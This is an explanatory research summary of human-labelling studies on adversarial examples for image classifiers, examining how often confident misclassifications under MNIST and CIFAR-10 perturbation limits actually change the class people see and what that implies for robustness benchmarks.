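In *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, Matyasko and Chau (2018) had people label adversarial images. They altered all 10,000 MNIST test images, moving each towards the class with the nearest boundary until the network was as confident in that class as it had been in the original one. They then divided the images into 400 assignments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay.

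They compared four defences with an undefended network, using both a fully connected network and the convolutional LeNet-5:

- One-step adversarial training with ε = 0.1.
- Virtual adversarial training, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images and needs no labels to do so.
- Margin maximisation, which increases the L2 distance to the boundary.
- Their own defence, in which a second network, the critic, learns to distinguish adversarial images from natural images of the target class. The classifier learns to have adversarial examples that the critic can't distinguish.

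The table shows the average size of the change as a fraction of the image's L2 norm, and the share of altered images that people gave the target label or the original label. The sizes are averages over ten training runs.

| Defence | Fully connected: size | Target | Original | LeNet-5: size | Target | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.6% | 98.7% | 0.21 | 2.5% | 96.5% |
| One-step adversarial training | 0.30 | 19.0% | 77.2% | 0.29 | 19.1% | 75.9% |
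| Virtual adversarial training | 0.36 | 35.1% | 59.7% | 0.33 | 26.8% | 67.7% |
| Margin maximisation | 0.45 | 60.5% | 34.5% | 0.47 | 81.8% | 13.2% |
| Adversary critic | 0.58 | 88.0% | 9.9% | 0.59 | 92.3% | 6.5% |

On the undefended networks, almost every confident mistake was real, meaning that people still saw the original digit. With the adversary critic, people usually agreed with the classifier's new answer, so most of the apparent mistakes weren't failures of the defence. One-step adversarial training helped much less, as about three quarters of its confident mistakes still looked like the original digit. This supports the criticism of that method. Even the best defence left real confident mistakes on 7 to 10% of the images.

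On both networks, people relabelled a larger share of images as the size of the change increased, so the study can't separate the effect of confidence from that of distance. It does show that distance to the boundary is an incomplete measure of a defence's effect. On the fully connected network, a Carlini-Wagner attack with default settings needed a change only 7% larger against margin maximisation than against virtual adversarial training. The matched-confidence attack needed a change 28% larger, and the share of images that people relabelled rose from 35% to 60%. Margin maximisation seems to have thickened the boundary as well as moved it.

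Each image had only one annotator. Careless answers probably made little difference, since people gave the original label to nearly all the images from the undefended networks. A more serious limitation is that the attack produced only one image per digit. Another search might find an image that the network misclassifies just as confidently but that people still label correctly. The results may also overstate the critic's benefit, because Matyasko and Chau used the same attack to train the defence and to make the images for labelling. They tested neither multi-step adversarial training nor any dataset other than MNIST.

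### Labels that should have changed

A robust classifier may also give an image its original label after a change within ε has led people to agree on a new class. Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example. Ordinary robust accuracy counts it as a success for the defence.

To find such images on MNIST, the researchers took a test digit, searched for a similar training image of another class, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, and blended the digit towards it as far as the L∞ limit allowed. They made 100 images this way at each limit, without attacking any classifier. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with untouched digits. The researchers counted a change of class only if at least 70% of the evaluators chose the same new label.

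| L∞ limit | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so ordinary disagreement can't explain these figures. The standard MNIST limit of 0.3 is already too large for some digits. A classifier that never changed its answer within that limit would score 100% on the usual benchmark, but it would mislabel an altered version of at least 21 of the 100 digits.

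By the usual measure, Mądry and colleagues' network was 92% accurate under PGD at ε = 0.3. But on images that a program had made at that limit and people had relabelled, the network never agreed with the human labels, while an undefended network agreed 33% of the time. These agreement rates come from a few dozen images at most. However, Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at different limits, and those trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it.

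A certificate that a classifier's label won't change doesn't help if the perturbation makes that label wrong. Zhang and colleagues proved that their classifier keeps the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

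The handmade images show that perturbations inside the box can change an image's class, but someone designed each one to do so. They don't show how often a PGD or high-κ attack changes the class by accident. In the same study, changing an average of only 26 of the 784 pixels was enough to make people agree on a new label for 55 of 100 digits. Attacks that alter few pixels, such as elastic-net attacks, may therefore change the digit too, even when the L1 distance is small.

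Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tests even larger changes by searching for images at least a set L2 distance from the original that a network still labels correctly. At a distance of 16 on CIFAR-10, about nine times the maximum L2 distance under the usual L∞ limit, the network kept the original label with almost complete confidence. A second, independently trained network recognised only 48.5% of the images. The human evidence comes from a pilot with five people. The images become coloured noise rather than another class, so the right response would be to reject them, but detectors based on the network's confidence caught none.

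### People at the CIFAR-10 benchmark limit

Changes on CIFAR-10 are usually much smaller, but even a change of 8/255 isn't always harmless. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their own network, which leads RobustBench with 73.71% robust accuracy. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

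People's average accuracy on the altered images works out at about 64%, roughly 25% below their accuracy on the clean ones. Nobody asked them to label the other 7,371 altered images, but if they had labelled all of those correctly, their average over the whole test set would have been 90.46%, which is therefore an upper estimate. This is close to the limit that Bartoldson and colleagues predict for ever larger networks and training sets. The match may mean that ambiguous images cause the limit, but two rough estimates could also agree by chance.

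An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images the network misclassified, 1,902 were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

At this limit, 72% of the measured failures still count as failures. The rule could err in either direction. One confident person could make an image valid even if everyone else saw another class. Some of the invalid images may also have been hard to recognise before the attack. Three researchers who knew the project are a small and unusual sample. AutoAttack counts any mistake, however confident the model is, so the result doesn't show whether people relabel confident mistakes more often than marginal ones.

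The result also comes from an unusually robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that images made to fool a robust network mislead people more than those made to fool an ordinary one. For a weak defence, the share of mistakes made on images that also mislead people is therefore probably below 28%.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar evidence from CIFAR-100, using attacks within 8/255 on a classifier that combines several resolutions. The successful changes "not infrequently" affected people in similar ways, but this wording is too vague to compare with Bartoldson and colleagues' count. The concern is greater at larger limits. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study by Sharif and colleagues in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

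### When a confident mistake still counts

The objection that high-confidence examples have changed class is therefore strongest for MNIST and for very robust networks. It is a weak defence of region voting on CIFAR-10, where the attack that tuned κ for each image beat the vote with an average root-mean-square change of only about 1.2 on the 0-to-255 scale. People would almost certainly still see the original object in these images, so they still count as failures of region voting.

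The same κ can also produce small changes on one network and changes large enough that they might alter the class people see on another. In He and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, κ = 40 required about 13 times as much distortion on a PGD-trained network as on an ordinary one. The average change was well below the benchmark limit on the ordinary network, but on the PGD-trained network it was larger than the changes Sharif and colleagues used to fool people. Whether a change alters the class depends on its pattern as well as its size. Without human labels, a success rate at κ = 40 on the PGD-trained network is hard to interpret.

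Some large changes leave the class clear to people. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people sorted photographs overlaid with geometric masks into ten classes. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty, while several models often did much worse, starting at the easiest level. An adversarially fine-tuned network did considerably better. The study used only 25 images per level, and the masked photographs were not high-κ examples, but the results show that a large visible change does not by itself excuse a model's error.

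Robust classifiers can also be confident about images that people confidently see as something else. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers favoured different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each classifier matched individual answers about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

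The two classifiers' average agreement with people was almost bound to be one half, because every answer had to agree with exactly one of them. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They matched people's answers 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other's 81.3% of the time. The images can't be used to test a defence at a given perturbation limit, because they aren't altered versions of real photographs. But they do show that robustness within such a limit doesn't make a classifier's confident answers agree with people's.
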